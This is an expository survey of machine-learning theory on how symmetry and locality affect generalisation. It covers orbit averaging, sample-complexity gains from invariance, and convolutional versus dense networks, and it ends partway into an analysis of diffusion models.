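Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) proved in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* that when the data have a symmetry, averaging a predictor over the symmetry group lowers its expected squared error by exactly the mean square of the part that averaging removes. Earlier theorems had shown only that symmetry lowers an upper bound on the error, which does not establish that the error itself falls.

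### Splitting a predictor in two

Take a predictor $f$ that outputs a number, and let $\bar f$ be its orbit average, the mean of $f(gx)$ over all transformations $g$ in the group. Write the predictor as this average plus a remainder:

$$f(x) = \bar f(x) + f^\perp(x).$$

The average $\bar f$ is invariant. The remainder $f - \bar f$ has mean zero over every orbit, because $\bar f$ equals the orbit's mean at each of its points.

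The theorem needs the following assumptions:

- The input distribution is invariant, so $X$ and $gX$ have the same distribution for every $g$.
- The correct answers are $Y = f^*(X) + \xi$, where $f^*$ is invariant and the noise $\xi$ has mean zero and finite variance and is independent of $X$.
- The measure of error is squared error.
- The group is compact, which covers all finite groups and rotations. For infinite groups, an integral replaces the sum in the average.

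The first step is to show that the remainder is *orthogonal* to every invariant function $s$, meaning that their product has an expected value of zero. For any $g$,

$$E[s(X)\,f^\perp(X)] = E[s(gX)\,f^\perp(gX)] = E[s(X)\,f^\perp(gX)].$$

The first equality holds because $X$ and $gX$ have the same distribution, and the second because $s$ is invariant. The left-hand side doesn't depend on $g$, so it equals the average of the right-hand side over the group. The average of $f^\perp(gX)$ over the group is zero, so the expected product is zero.

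Now expand the error of $f$. The noise contributes its own variance and nothing else, which leaves

$$E[(Y-f(X))^2] = E[\xi^2] + E[(f^*-\bar f - f^\perp)^2] = E[\xi^2] + E[(f^*-\bar f)^2] + E[(f^\perp)^2].$$

The cross term is zero because $f^*-\bar f$ is invariant and therefore orthogonal to the remainder. The first two terms on the right sum to the error of $\bar f$, so averaging lowers the error by exactly $E[f^\perp(X)^2]$. The same proof covers equivariance if we undo the transformation on each output before averaging.

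For example, suppose the input is −1 or 1 with equal probability, the group swaps the two, and the correct output is always 2. A predictor that outputs 2 at −1 and 6 at 1 has a mean squared error of 8. Its orbit average is 4 at both points, which has a mean squared error of 4. The remainder, the predictor minus its orbit average, is −2 at −1 and 2 at 1, so its mean square is also 4, and the two sum to the original error of 8.

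If the input were −1 nine times out of ten, the original predictor's error would be only 1.6, while the averaged predictor's would still be 4. Averaging would then increase the error even though the correct answers are symmetric, because it mixes a good answer for the common input with a bad answer for the rare one. *Symmetry and Generalisation in Machine Learning* (Elesedy, 2023) uses a similar two-point example to show that orthogonality can fail when the input distribution isn't invariant.

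### What the theorem leaves open

The formula for the gain does not use labels, so one can estimate the gain for a trained network from unlabelled inputs by transforming each input and measuring how much the output varies. If the network has already learned the symmetry, its output barely varies and it has almost nothing to gain. For instance, Michaeli and Soudry's baseline network was already close to shift-invariant, and making it almost exactly invariant did not improve its ordinary accuracy.

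The theorem compares a predictor with its own average, not with a network that has the symmetry built in from the start. Such a network follows a different path during training and could end at a worse solution, as the strictly rotation-invariant network of Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues apparently did.

The guarantee also doesn't apply to classification accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels an image "cat" when its score is positive, and gives a cat the scores 1, 1 and −5 in three poses. It is right in two of the three poses, but the average score is −1, so the averaged classifier is wrong in all three. Elesedy has a related reservation about *test-time augmentation*, the common practice of averaging a network's outputs over transformed copies of each test image. The theorem may help explain why this works, but practitioners usually average class probabilities and count correct labels, which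 the theorem doesn't cover.

### When the symmetry holds only partly

If the correct answer $f^*$ has a remainder of its own, $f^{*\perp}$, the cross term no longer vanishes. The gain from averaging becomes

$$E[(f^\perp)^2] - 2E[f^{*\perp} f^\perp] = E[(f^\perp - f^{*\perp})^2] - E[(f^{*\perp})^2].$$

The first term on the right is the error that $f$ makes in estimating the asymmetric part of the truth. The second is the error from ignoring that part, which is a lower bound on the error of every invariant model. Averaging helps when estimating the asymmetric part poorly adds more error than ignoring it.

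A straight-line fit shows how the effect of invariance on test error depends on the amount of data. Let $y = b + \beta x + \text{noise}$, where $x$ is symmetric about zero and both $x$ and the noise have variance 1. A straight line that is invariant to the reflection replacing $x$ with $-x$ has zero slope, so the invariant fit is the mean of the training values of $y$. The free fit estimates both $b$ and $\beta$ by least squares.

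Estimating one number from $n$ examples adds about $1/n$ to the expected squared error on new inputs. The free fit estimates two numbers. The invariant fit estimates one but also loses $\beta^2$ by ignoring the slope. To leading order, the errors in excess of the noise are therefore

$$\text{invariant fit: } \beta^2 + \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{free fit: } \frac{2}{n}.$$

| Examples | Free fit | Invariant fit, β = 0 | Invariant fit, β = 0.1 |
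|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 400 | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.011 |

With $\beta = 0$ the symmetry is exact, and building it in halves the excess error at every sample size. The total error falls by less than half because it also includes noise that neither fit can predict. With 100 examples, it falls only from 1.02 to 1.01.

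With $\beta = 0.1$, the slope accounts for about 1% of the variation in $y$. The two errors are equal at $n = 1/\beta^2$, so the invariant fit has the lower error below about 100 examples and the higher error above. A slightly wrong symmetry can therefore reduce test error when data are scarce. This agrees with Petrache and Trivedi's bound, in which the best amount of symmetry decreases as the sample grows.

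### The gain in larger linear models

Elesedy and Zaidi also calculated the gain for linear predictors with $d$ weights, fitted by least squares to inputs from a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction. If $n$ is greater than $d+1$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, averaging lowers the expected error by

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\dim A}{n-d-1},$$

where $\dim A$ is the number of independent directions in weight space that averaging removes. With 100 weights, 1,000 examples and noise of variance 1, the free fit has an excess error of 0.1112. The table shows how much of this three symmetries remove.

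| Symmetry | Transformations in the group | Directions removed | Excess error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection of one input | 2 | 1 | 0.0011 |
| Shifts around a ring of 100 pixels | 100 | 99 | 0.1101 |
| All permutations of the 100 pixels | about $10^{158}$ | 99 | 0.1101 |

Invariance to pixel shifts or to pixel permutations gives a linear model the same gain, even though there are far more permutations than shifts, because the only linear functions invariant to either are multiples of the sum of all the pixels. The gain depends on how much the symmetry restricts the model.

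The calculated gain becomes infinite when there are about as many examples as weights. The fit without the symmetry is then very unstable, so the gain is due as much to a bad baseline as to the symmetry. With fewer examples than weights, averaging over the symmetry helps even when there is no noise, because the data don't determine all the weights.

A similar result holds for kernel regression, which also describes very wide networks. Elesedy proved a lower bound on the gain from averaging in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Invariance in Kernel Methods*. The bound is positive whenever the kernel can represent any function that isn't invariant, so kernel regression with such a kernel never learns exact invariance from noisy data. With a fixed penalty on large solutions, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of training examples $n$ grows.

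### How many examples is a symmetry worth?

Other theorists express the gain as a saving in examples. Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, proved that if kernel regression treats all $|G|$ transformed copies of an image alike, each labelled image is worth about $|G|$ labelled images when the sample is large enough.

Counting orbits shows why the sample has to be large. For black-and-white images on the ring of six pixels, invariance cuts the number of answers to determine from 64 to 14, a factor of 4.6. The factor is below 6 because some images, such as stripes, have short orbits. On a ring of 20 pixels, there are 1,048,576 images and 52,488 orbits. Short orbits are so rare there that the factor, 19.98, almost equals the number of shifts.

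Bietti and colleagues use the same kind of count for functions on a sphere, ordered from smooth to finely varying. The smoothest function is a constant, which is already invariant, so the symmetry does not reduce the number of examples needed to learn it. As the functions become finer, the invariant fraction approaches $1/|G|$. A learner needs many examples to fit fine detail, so the reduction approaches the full factor of $|G|$ only as the sample grows. In high dimensions, this can take an enormous number of examples.

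Their theorem assumes that the inputs are spread evenly over the sphere, that the target is exactly invariant, and that the noise has limited variance. They say that Mei and colleagues (2021) studied a different case, in which the number of input dimensions $d$ grows with the sample size. In that case, an ordinary kernel needs about $d^{\ell}$ examples to learn a polynomial of degree $\ell$, and a kernel invariant to cyclic shifts needs about $d^{\ell-1}$. The saving is again a factor of $d$, the number of shifts, though for some larger groups the saving is smaller than the size of the group.

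A symmetry that greatly reduces the number of examples needed doesn't necessarily reduce error by much. If all we know about the target function is that it changes at a limited rate, the error bound that Bietti and colleagues derive falls as $n^{-2/(d+1)}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the number of pixels. An exact symmetry with $|G|$ transformations at best replaces $n$ with $n|G|$. For a ring of six pixels, the six shifts multiply the bound by $6^{-2/7}$, a reduction of 40%. For a 32×32 image, the 1,024 shifts multiply it by $1024^{-2/1025}$, a reduction of only 1.3%, because in so many dimensions even 1,024 times as much data would hardly help. The bound assumes inputs spread evenly over a sphere, which is far from true of photographs, so these figures don't predict the results of real networks. They do show that the value of the extra examples depends on how fast the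 learner improves with data.

Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, extended the theory from spheres to smooth closed spaces in general, and from finite groups to continuous ones. Their error bound is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2\,\text{vol}(M/G)}{n}\right)^{s/(s+d/2)},$$

where $s$ measures the smoothness of the target, $M/G$ is the space in which each orbit counts as a single point, and $d$ is now the dimension of that space. A finite group divides the volume by $|G|$, which has the same effect as multiplying $n$ by $|G|$. A continuous group can also lower the dimension, which makes the error fall faster with every further example.

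For instance, a function on the surface of a globe that is invariant to rotation about the axis depends only on latitude, so $d$ falls from 2 to 1. With $s = 2$, the exponent rises from 2/3 to 4/5. To cut the error bound by a factor of 100, an ordinary kernel needs 1,000 times as many examples, while the invariant kernel needs about 316 times as many. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also proved that no other method can do better by more than a constant factor on the hardest targets of this kind.

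These results are for fixed kernels. A network that learns its own features could learn part of the symmetry from the data, as the adaptable kernels of Tomàs and colleagues did with addition. Building in the symmetry would then save fewer training examples.

### Bounds on capacity

An older approach bounds the gap between training and test error using the model class's *capacity*, which can be measured by how well its models can fit random labels. Elesedy and Zaidi prove that averaging models over the symmetry never raises this capacity, and lowers it by at most the capacity of the parts of the models that averaging removes. They point out that this doesn't establish a strict benefit.

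*Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Model Invariance from a Data Perspective* (Zhu, An and Huang, 2021) bounds the capacity of invariant models using the smallest subset of the training examples from which the transformations can recreate all the others. If this subset contains $N$ of the $n$ training examples and the models' outputs lie between $-B$ and $B$, the capacity of any invariant class is at most $24B\sqrt{N/n}$. The bound is useless for rotations of CIFAR-10 images. No two images are rotated copies of each other, so $N = n$ and the bound is 24 times the largest possible output.

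To get round this, Zhu and colleagues assumed that the model's output changes at a limited rate, so that near matches also count. They estimated the size of the subset for several transformations on four image datasets. Cropping gave the smallest subset on three of them, and changing the viewpoint gave the smallest on the fourth, a collection of 3D objects. Transformations with smaller subsets also tended to produce a smaller gap between training and test error in trained networks. This correlation covers a handful of transformations, but it suggests that a symmetry helps most when it links many of the examples that occur in the data.

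### An experiment with a known symmetry

Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, trained small networks to test whether larger symmetry groups save more training examples. The inputs were points in a flat ring, and the labels alternated between two classes around the ring, like petals and the gaps between them. With $n$ petals, $n$ rotations leave the labels unchanged. The invariant network passed all $n$ rotated copies of a point through the same small network and averaged the outputs.

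The table gives the smallest training set with which at least three of five runs reached 80% accuracy. The sizes tested doubled at each step, from 50 to 6,400. In the misaligned network, the step between rotated copies was 0.7 times the correct angle.

| Petals | Correct rotations | No constraint | Misaligned rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 800 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 800 |
| 6 | 100 | 800 | 3,200 |
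| 8 | 200 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 12 | 400 | 6,400 | never |

The correct symmetry reduced the number of examples needed by factors of 1, 4, 8, 8 and 16, compared with predicted factors of 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12. Adly summarises these results with an *exchange rate*, which is 1 if doubling the size of the symmetry group doubles the reduction factor. The estimated rate was 1.28, with a 95% interval from 0.92 to 2.05 that does not account for random variation between training runs.

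A smaller replication that allowed for this variation gave a mean exchange rate of 0.54, with an interval from −0.63 to 1.72, which includes zero. Its saving with 12 petals was a factor of 2 instead of 16. The exchange rate also fell from 0.96 to 0.14 as the target accuracy rose from 70% to 85%. A third run with more closely spaced training sizes gave −0.82, with an interval too wide to be informative. Adly chose the exchange rate as the main measure after seeing the first results, and calls the study exploratory. The study supports a substantial saving on this task, but not one equal to the size of the group.

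The misaligned network needed at least four times as many examples as the unconstrained one in every row where it reached the target. This comparison relies on the raw counts, because Adly's statistical test establishes only that the misaligned network's exchange rate was worse than the correct network's. A control with ordinary weight decay did no better than the unconstrained network. So averaging or restricting the model isn't enough, and the rotations have to match the task. However, the misaligned rotations don't form a group, because $n$ steps of 0.7 times the correct angle end at 252 degrees instead of a full turn. The network was therefore not exactly invariant to a wrong symmetry, which may be why it could still reach 80%.

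Adly also trained a network on all the rotated copies but tested it on only one copy of each test point. In the main experiment, this network never reached 80% accuracy with three or more petals. When the replication also averaged the network's outputs over the rotated copies of each test point, it matched the invariant network exactly, including its accuracy after every pass through the data.

The decomposition explains both results. The training loss used the average of the outputs over the rotated copies, so it constrained $\bar f$ but not the remainder $f^\perp$. The output on a single test copy includes the remainder, which averaging over the copies removes. Ordinary data augmentation penalises the error on each copy separately, which pushes the remainder towards zero during training, so the failure with single test points is not evidence against ordinary augmentation.

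The invariant network saved data but not computation, because it ran the small network $n$ times for every input. If it needs $n$ times fewer examples, training takes about the same total computation.

### The cost in expressive power

A correct symmetry can also make a network of a given size less capable. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Drawback of Enforcing Equivariance and its Compensation*, demonstrate this with a function of two numbers,

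$$\max(|a|, |b|, |a-b|) = \sigma(a) + \sigma(-b) + \sigma(b-a),$$

where $\sigma$ is the rectifier. The function stays the same if one swaps $a$ and $b$ or changes the sign of both. An ordinary network with one hidden layer can compute it with three units, one for each term on the right.

If every layer must be equivariant, the smallest network has six units instead of three. A unit that computes $\sigma(a)$ must be paired with one that computes $\sigma(-a)$, because a change of sign turns one into the other, and the same goes for the other two units. The six-unit network computes the same function, $\tfrac12(|a|+|b|+|a-b|)$. An invariant network with a single unit can compute only zero.

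Adding units makes up for this. Chen and colleagues prove that an equivariant network needs at most twice as many units to compute any invariant function that an ordinary network of this kind can compute exactly. If the ordinary network only approximates the target, an equivariant one with $|G|$ times as many units can do at least as well on symmetric data. It can compute the orbit average of the ordinary network, which is no worse than the original by Elesedy and Zaidi's theorem.

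The larger network can still have fewer free weights, because the symmetry forces many of them to be equal. In the example, the six-unit network has five free weights and the three-unit network has nine. Chen and colleagues infer that the equivariant network should generalise better, but they don't train networks to test this. The result affects how to read experiments, because a comparison at equal width puts the equivariant network at a disadvantage, while a comparison at equal numbers of free weights, such as Cohen and Welling's, allows it more feature maps and more computation.

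## Does the gain come from translation symmetry or from locality?

On small photographs, most of a convolutional network's advantage over a dense one comes from locality. Theorems about averaging over a group can't show this, because they compare models that differ only in symmetry. Researchers separate the effects of locality and weight sharing by also testing a locally connected network, which has the convolutional network's small windows but doesn't share weights between them.

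### Removing weight sharing on real images

Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, trained all three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The deep convolutional network had eight convolutional layers and the shallow one had one, each followed by two dense layers.

| Network, data and epochs | Dense | Locally connected | Convolutional |
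|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, CIFAR-10, 400 | 64.78% | 86.13% | 88.84% |
| Deep, CIFAR-100, 400 | 36.61% | 58.58% | 63.73% |
| Deep, SVHN, 400 | 92.52% | 95.71% | 95.65% |
| Shallow, CIFAR-10, 400 | 72.77% | 81.52% | 84.14% |
| Shallow, CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 78.63% | 85.86% | 87.05% |

In the deep network on CIFAR-10, locality raised accuracy by 21.4 points and weight sharing added another 2.7. On house numbers, sharing made no difference. Training for 4,000 epochs instead of 400 reduced the gain from sharing to 1.2 points in the shallow network but increased it to 3.7 in the deep one.

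The experiment probably understates how much weight sharing can help. All the networks end in dense layers, so sharing could make their features equivariant but not their output invariant. The comparison also adds locality before sharing, so any gain that either restriction could have provided alone counts towards locality. A network with shared weights and full-width filters would show how large this overlap is, but the experiment doesn't include one.

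Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*, included pooling in a similar comparison of eight-layer networks on CIFAR-10. Local connectivity improved accuracy over the dense network, and weight sharing improved it significantly further. Weight sharing with global average pooling gave the best accuracy, but pooling barely improved the locally connected network without weight sharing. Averaging over positions gives shift invariance only if every position computes the same feature, so pooling is useful only with weight sharing.

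### Why a dense network doesn't find the convolutional solution

A wide enough dense network can compute the same function as any convolutional one if some of its weights are zero and others are equal. The difference in accuracy must therefore come from training, which doesn't find those weights. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) traces this failure to a symmetry of the training procedure.

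The symmetry involves rotations of the input space. Such a rotation $U$ replaces each pixel value with a weighted mixture of all the pixel values, while preserving the lengths of images and the angles between them. Unlike turning a photograph, this usually makes it look like noise.

Suppose the first layer of a dense network computes $Wx$ from an image $x$. If we apply the same rotation $U$ of pixel space to every image and replace the weights with $WU^{\mathsf T}$, the layer computes $WU^{\mathsf T}Ux = Wx$, so all later layers receive the same numbers. Each step of gradient descent preserves this match, so the two networks continue to agree throughout training. If the starting weights are Gaussian, $W$ and $WU^{\mathsf T}$ are equally likely. A dense network therefore does just as well, on average, when all the training and test images are scrambled with the same rotation. Scrambling destroys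 the information about which pixels are neighbours, so this information can't have been helping the network.

A small example shows how rotation symmetry can increase the number of training examples a learner needs. Each image has $d$ pixels, all zero except one, which is either 1 or −1, and the label is that pixel's sign. A convolutional network with one-pixel filters and global pooling can compute the sum of the pixels, so it needs only one example to learn which sign goes with which label. A learner with the rotation symmetry makes predictions that depend only on the inner products between the new image and the training images. With fewer than $d/2$ training examples, the new image's non-zero pixel is more likely than not to have been zero in every training image. All the inner products are then zero, and the learner can only guess. Guesses are wrong half the time, so its overall error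 is at least 25%. For images of 1,000 pixels, 499 examples are therefore not enough to bring the error below 25%.

The main theorem concerns inputs of $2d$ independent normal values. If $u$ is the first half of the input and $v$ the second, the label is

$$\text{sign}\big(\|u\|^2 - \|v\|^2\big),$$

where the double bars stand for length. The label therefore states whether the first half has more energy than the second. To get below a certain fixed error, any learner with the rotation symmetry needs on the order of $d^2$ examples. A two-layer convolutional network needs a number that doesn't depend on $d$.

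The proof counts the tasks that the dense network has to distinguish. Normal inputs have the same distribution after any rotation, so a learner that succeeds on this task must succeed equally on every rotated version of it. Some of these versions rotate one half of the input and take the sign of its inner product with the other half. A rotation in $d$ dimensions has $d(d-1)/2$ free parameters, and the number of clearly different versions grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The inputs carry no information about which version is correct, and each label supplies at most one bit, so the learner needs a number of labels roughly proportional to $d^2$. For a 32×32 colour image, $2d$ is 3,072 and the rotation has about 1.2 million free parameters.

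The convolutional network squares every value and adds up the squares in each half, so it has only two output weights and a bias to learn. It doesn't benefit from invariance to shifts, because shifting the input by half its length swaps the halves and reverses the label. Li and colleagues also show that order $d$ examples suffice if each squared value has its own output weight. On this task, working with individual pixels instead of arbitrary mixtures of them reduces the number of examples needed from order $d^2$ to order $d$, and giving all the pixels in each half the same weight reduces it to a constant.

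The argument fails for some training methods, such as Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that scales the step for each weight separately. This scaling breaks the symmetry under rotations but not under permutations of the pixels. For such methods the lower bound is only of order $d$. The bound comes from a task much like the one on the ring of eight pixels, in which the learner must tell two neighbouring bright pixels from two with a gap between them. A learner unaffected by the order of the pixels needs at least $d/10$ examples to get its error down to 25%, whereas a convolutional network needs nine examples to have a 99% chance of making no errors, whatever the size of the image.

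### What each restriction is worth

A photograph of a cat contains a local pattern that could have been anywhere, but the two halves in that theorem do not. Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, make this criticism and propose a more realistic task. Each image consists of $k$ patches of $d$ numbers. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed but unknown signal multiplied by 1 or −1, and the label is that sign. Random noise covers the whole image.

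The table gives the number of examples needed to reach a fixed error, leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and a factor for the strength of the noise. The last column is for a 1,024-pixel image with 16 patches.

| Network | Examples needed | $k=16$, $d=64$ |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | at least $k^2d$ | 16,384 |
| Locally connected | between $kd$ and $k(k+d)$ | 1,024 to 1,280 |
| Convolutional | at most $k+d$ | 80 |

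The dense network has to learn a separate signal for each of the $k$ patches, and each signal could be any direction in the space of all $kd$ pixel values. The locally connected network also has to learn $k$ signals, but each has only $d$ numbers. The convolutional network learns one signal from all the patches together. Locality and sharing each reduce the number of training examples needed by a factor of at least $kd/(k+d)$, which is 12.8 here and approaches $k$ for large patches. The lower bounds assume a training algorithm with the relevant rotation symmetry, such as gradient descent from Gaussian initial weights.

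Weight sharing helps as much as locality on this task, whereas on CIFAR-10 it helped far less. One difference is that the patches here have nothing in common except the signal, while neighbouring parts of a photograph resemble each other. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, studied how such correlations affect the gain. In their model, a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher", a small convolutional network with fixed weights. The input has $P$ positions with $D$ features each, and the student is trained on each example only once.

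When the positions are independent, the convolutional student learns exactly $P$ times faster than the locally connected one. Each example corrects the shared filter once from each of the $P$ positions, but each separate filter only once.

Correlations between positions reduce this advantage. If the labels are noisy, every student retains some error in its weights. A shared filter repeats its error at every position, and when the inputs are correlated these errors add up instead of cancelling. Mori and Weber's formulas imply that, with six positions, a correlation of 0.5 and a teacher of standard size, the convolutional student's final error is about 3.2 times that of the locally connected student at the same small learning rate. When each student uses its best learning rate, the locally connected one does better in short training runs and the convolutional one does better in long runs. The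 model gives every pair of positions the same correlation, but in photographs correlation falls with distance, so these figures don't apply directly to them.

Locality matters much less in this model. A student whose filter is wider than the teacher's needs on the order of $D\log D$ examples instead of $D$. Several shifted copies of the teacher's filter fit inside the wider one, and the student makes no progress until small random differences in its starting weights favour one copy. But $P$ stays fixed as $D$ grows, so the result is only weak evidence about how many more examples are needed when a unit is connected to thousands of pixels.

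### Patterns that gradient descent can't find

Locality can also determine whether training succeeds in a reasonable time. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2020) considers inputs of $n$ bits whose label depends on $k$ consecutive bits at a fixed but unknown position. When $k$ is about $\log n$, gradient descent can train a convolutional network of moderate size to solve any such task. It fails with a dense network unless the number of units grows faster than any power of $n$.

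The convolutional network starts with random filters that each respond to exactly one pattern of $k$ bits. Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues (2023), in *Kernels, Data & Physics*, compare covering every pattern to collecting coupons, where getting all $N$ kinds takes about $N\log N$ draws. For $k=10$ there are 1,024 patterns, so about 7,100 random filters should cover them all. Training then only has to find the right output weight for each filter, which is an easy linear problem.

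The hard case for the dense network is parity, where the label depends on whether the number of 1s among the $k$ bits is even or odd. The random starting weights don't favour adjacent bits, so ten adjacent bits are as hard to find as any other ten. A string of 1,000 bits has about $2.6\times10^{23}$ sets of ten, and only 991 of them are windows of adjacent bits. The first gradient is therefore almost zero. With a million hidden units, the bound puts the expected squared length of its first-layer part below $4\times10^{-15}$.

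The proof for the convolutional network never uses weight sharing, and Malach and Shalev-Shwartz note that a locally connected network does just as well. But the relevant bits are always in the same place, so weight sharing can't help on this task. They also found that convolutional networks beat dense ones on CIFAR-10 regardless of the number of weights in each. The saving in parameters, which the 1989 digit reader's designers emphasised, therefore can't be the whole explanation.

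### When weight sharing has no effect

In one theoretical limit, weight sharing makes no difference. Novak and colleagues studied *Bayesian* networks, which average the predictions of all possible weight settings, giving more influence to those that fit the training data better. With infinitely many channels, the networks' predictions depend only on a fixed kernel, as in Perin and Deny's wide networks. Without pooling, this kernel is the same for convolutional and locally connected networks.

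The kernel measures how strongly the outputs for two images vary together when the weights are random. A dense output layer has an independent random weight for each position, so the products of features at different positions average to zero. Only comparisons of the same position in both images remain, and these don't depend on whether other positions use the same filter. Pooling restores the comparisons between different positions.

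The table gives the similarity of two images on the ring of six pixels for a linear layer with one-pixel filters. Each image has one bright pixel, and the two bright pixels are in different places. Similarity is scaled so that each image has similarity 1 to itself.

| | Dense output | Global average pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights | 0 | 0 |
| Shared weights | 0 | 1 |

In the infinite limit, weight sharing makes a difference only in combination with pooling, so without pooling any advantage over dense networks must come from locality. This agrees with Perin and Deny's finding that a convolutional network with a dense output was not guaranteed to recognise a digit in a position missing from the training data. The infinite-limit result doesn't carry over to ordinary trained networks, in which Novak and colleagues found a clear benefit from sharing even without pooling.

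Some bounds on the gap between training and test error don't distinguish the two networks either. Pitas, Loukas and colleagues (2019), in *The role of invariance in spectral complexity-based generalization bounds*, derived bounds from the sizes of the weight matrices. Small filters make these bounds much tighter, but weight sharing changes them by logarithmic factors at most. Pitas and colleagues regard this as a defect of the bounds, which exceed the real gap by several orders of magnitude. Bounds this loose can be equal even if the real gaps differ, so their equality doesn't show that locality accounts for the whole gain.

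They support this reading by replacing half of the images in a CIFAR-10 sample with shifted copies of the other half. At the same value of the complexity measure, a convolutional network had a smaller generalisation gap on the altered data. The measure evidently doesn't capture everything that affects the gap, but the experiment compares datasets, not architectures, so it doesn't show how much of the effect is due to weight sharing.

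### Locality and the learning curve

Locality can change how fast the error falls with more data, whereas shift symmetry multiplies the effective number of examples by a fixed factor. Bietti and colleagues' bound on the error falls as $n^{-2/(d+1)}$ for $n$ training examples and images of $d$ pixels, with or without the symmetry. For a 32×32 image, halving the bound takes about $10^{154}$ times as many examples. If the target is instead a sum of functions of 3×3 patches, and the same formula applies with $d=9$, it takes 32 times as many.

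*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) shows that infinitely wide convolutional networks adapt to the spatial scale of a local target function and avoid the extremely slow learning typical of high-dimensional data. Mori and Weber summarise a 2021 paper by Favero and colleagues that compared the two restrictions directly and found that locality, not translation invariance, determined the exponent of the learning curve. These results are for fixed kernels and local targets. They make locality the more important restriction when there is a lot of data, although the fixed factor from shift symmetry is still valuable when examples are scarce.

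### Locality and the solutions gradient descent can reach

Gradient descent itself favours some solutions that fit the training data over others, partly because of its step size. If the training loss curves too sharply around a solution, each step overshoots and training moves away from it. With a step size of $\eta$, gradient descent can settle only where the greatest curvature is at most $2/\eta$.

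Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined how much this limit on curvature restricts a two-layer network in *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?*. The limit penalises large weights, strongly for units that respond to many inputs and weakly for units that respond to very few. When the images lie on a high-dimensional sphere, a unit in a dense network can respond to only one training image. The network can then use such units to memorise labels with almost no penalty, so the limit gives no guarantee about performance on new data.

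A unit with a small window receives patches instead of whole images. Each patch contains only a small part of an image's energy, so the patches lie close together near zero, and a unit can hardly respond to one without responding to many others. For small patches of large images, Liang and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between training and test error that shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/6}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. This is slow, since halving the bound takes 64 times as many examples, but the dense network has no such guarantee.

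The argument doesn't need weight sharing. The main proof assumes shared weights and pooling for simplicity, and a second version drops the sharing. The result does depend on how the patches are distributed. If every training image contains a patch that a single filter can separate from all the others, a network with small windows can also memorise any labels without exceeding the limit on curvature.

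Photographs seem to be a favourable case for locality. In CIFAR-10, a 3×3 colour patch has 27 numbers, but three directions account for 90% of the variation among patches. Whole images need more than 100 directions. When Liang and colleagues added noise to the labels, a two-layer dense network fitted the noise and a convolutional one largely did not. The convolutional network also had shared weights and pooling, so the experiment doesn't show that the benefit came from locality alone.

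### Dense networks that become local

A dense network can also learn locality in training, with the right penalty on its weights. Neyshabur modified *LASSO*, a method that penalises the absolute size of every weight and sets small weights to exactly zero, to remove weights more aggressively. The shallow dense network reached 85.19% on CIFAR-10 with this method, compared with 78.63% after 4,000 epochs of ordinary training. The locally connected version reached 85.86%, so the penalty closed about nine tenths of the gap between the ordinarily trained dense network and the locally connected one.

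Most of the connections that survived in the first layer were to pixels close together, although the design included no information about which pixels were neighbours. The network would have done equally well if someone had shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way. The filters were also sparser than ordinary ones. They skipped some pixels within their neighbourhood and so covered a larger area with few weights.

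This fits the theory of Li and colleagues. A penalty on absolute values treats a single pixel differently from a mixture of pixels, so it breaks the rotation symmetry that makes dense networks need so many examples. But such a penalty isn't always necessary. Mori and Weber cite work by Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) in which local filters emerged in dense networks because the inputs, like natural images, were not normally distributed.

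Neyshabur's method removes weights but doesn't make the remaining ones equal, so the network had no built-in translation symmetry. Its accuracy still came close to that of the locally connected network.

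## Do the built-in constraints predict what an image generator produces?

Locality and equivariance to shifts closely predict the individual outputs of small convolutional image generators, once one has measured the size of the neighbourhood the network uses. However, generators without these constraints also learn to work locally, so the architecture may not be the main reason the prediction succeeds.

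An image generator generalises if it produces new images that could plausibly have come from the same source as its training images. The generators discussed here are *diffusion models*. In training, the network learns to estimate a clean image from a copy with random noise added. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise in many small steps, using the network's estimate at each step.

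### Why a perfect diffusion model would only copy

A diffusion model that did its training task perfectly could only reproduce its training images. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain why. Write a noisy image as

$$x = \sqrt{a}\,u + \sqrt{1-a}\,\eta,$$

where $u$ is the clean image, $\eta$ is the noise, and $a$ falls from 1 to 0 as noise replaces the image. Training minimises squared error, so the best estimate of $u$ is the average of the training images $u_i$, each weighted by the probability that $x$ came from it. This estimate determines the *score*, which is the direction in which $x$ becomes more probable:

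$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1-a}\sum_i w_i(x)\,(\sqrt{a}\,u_i - x), \qquad w_i(x) = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\|x-\sqrt{a}\,u_i\|^2/2(1-a)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\!\big(-\|x-\sqrt{a}\,u_j\|^2/2(1-a)\big)}.$$

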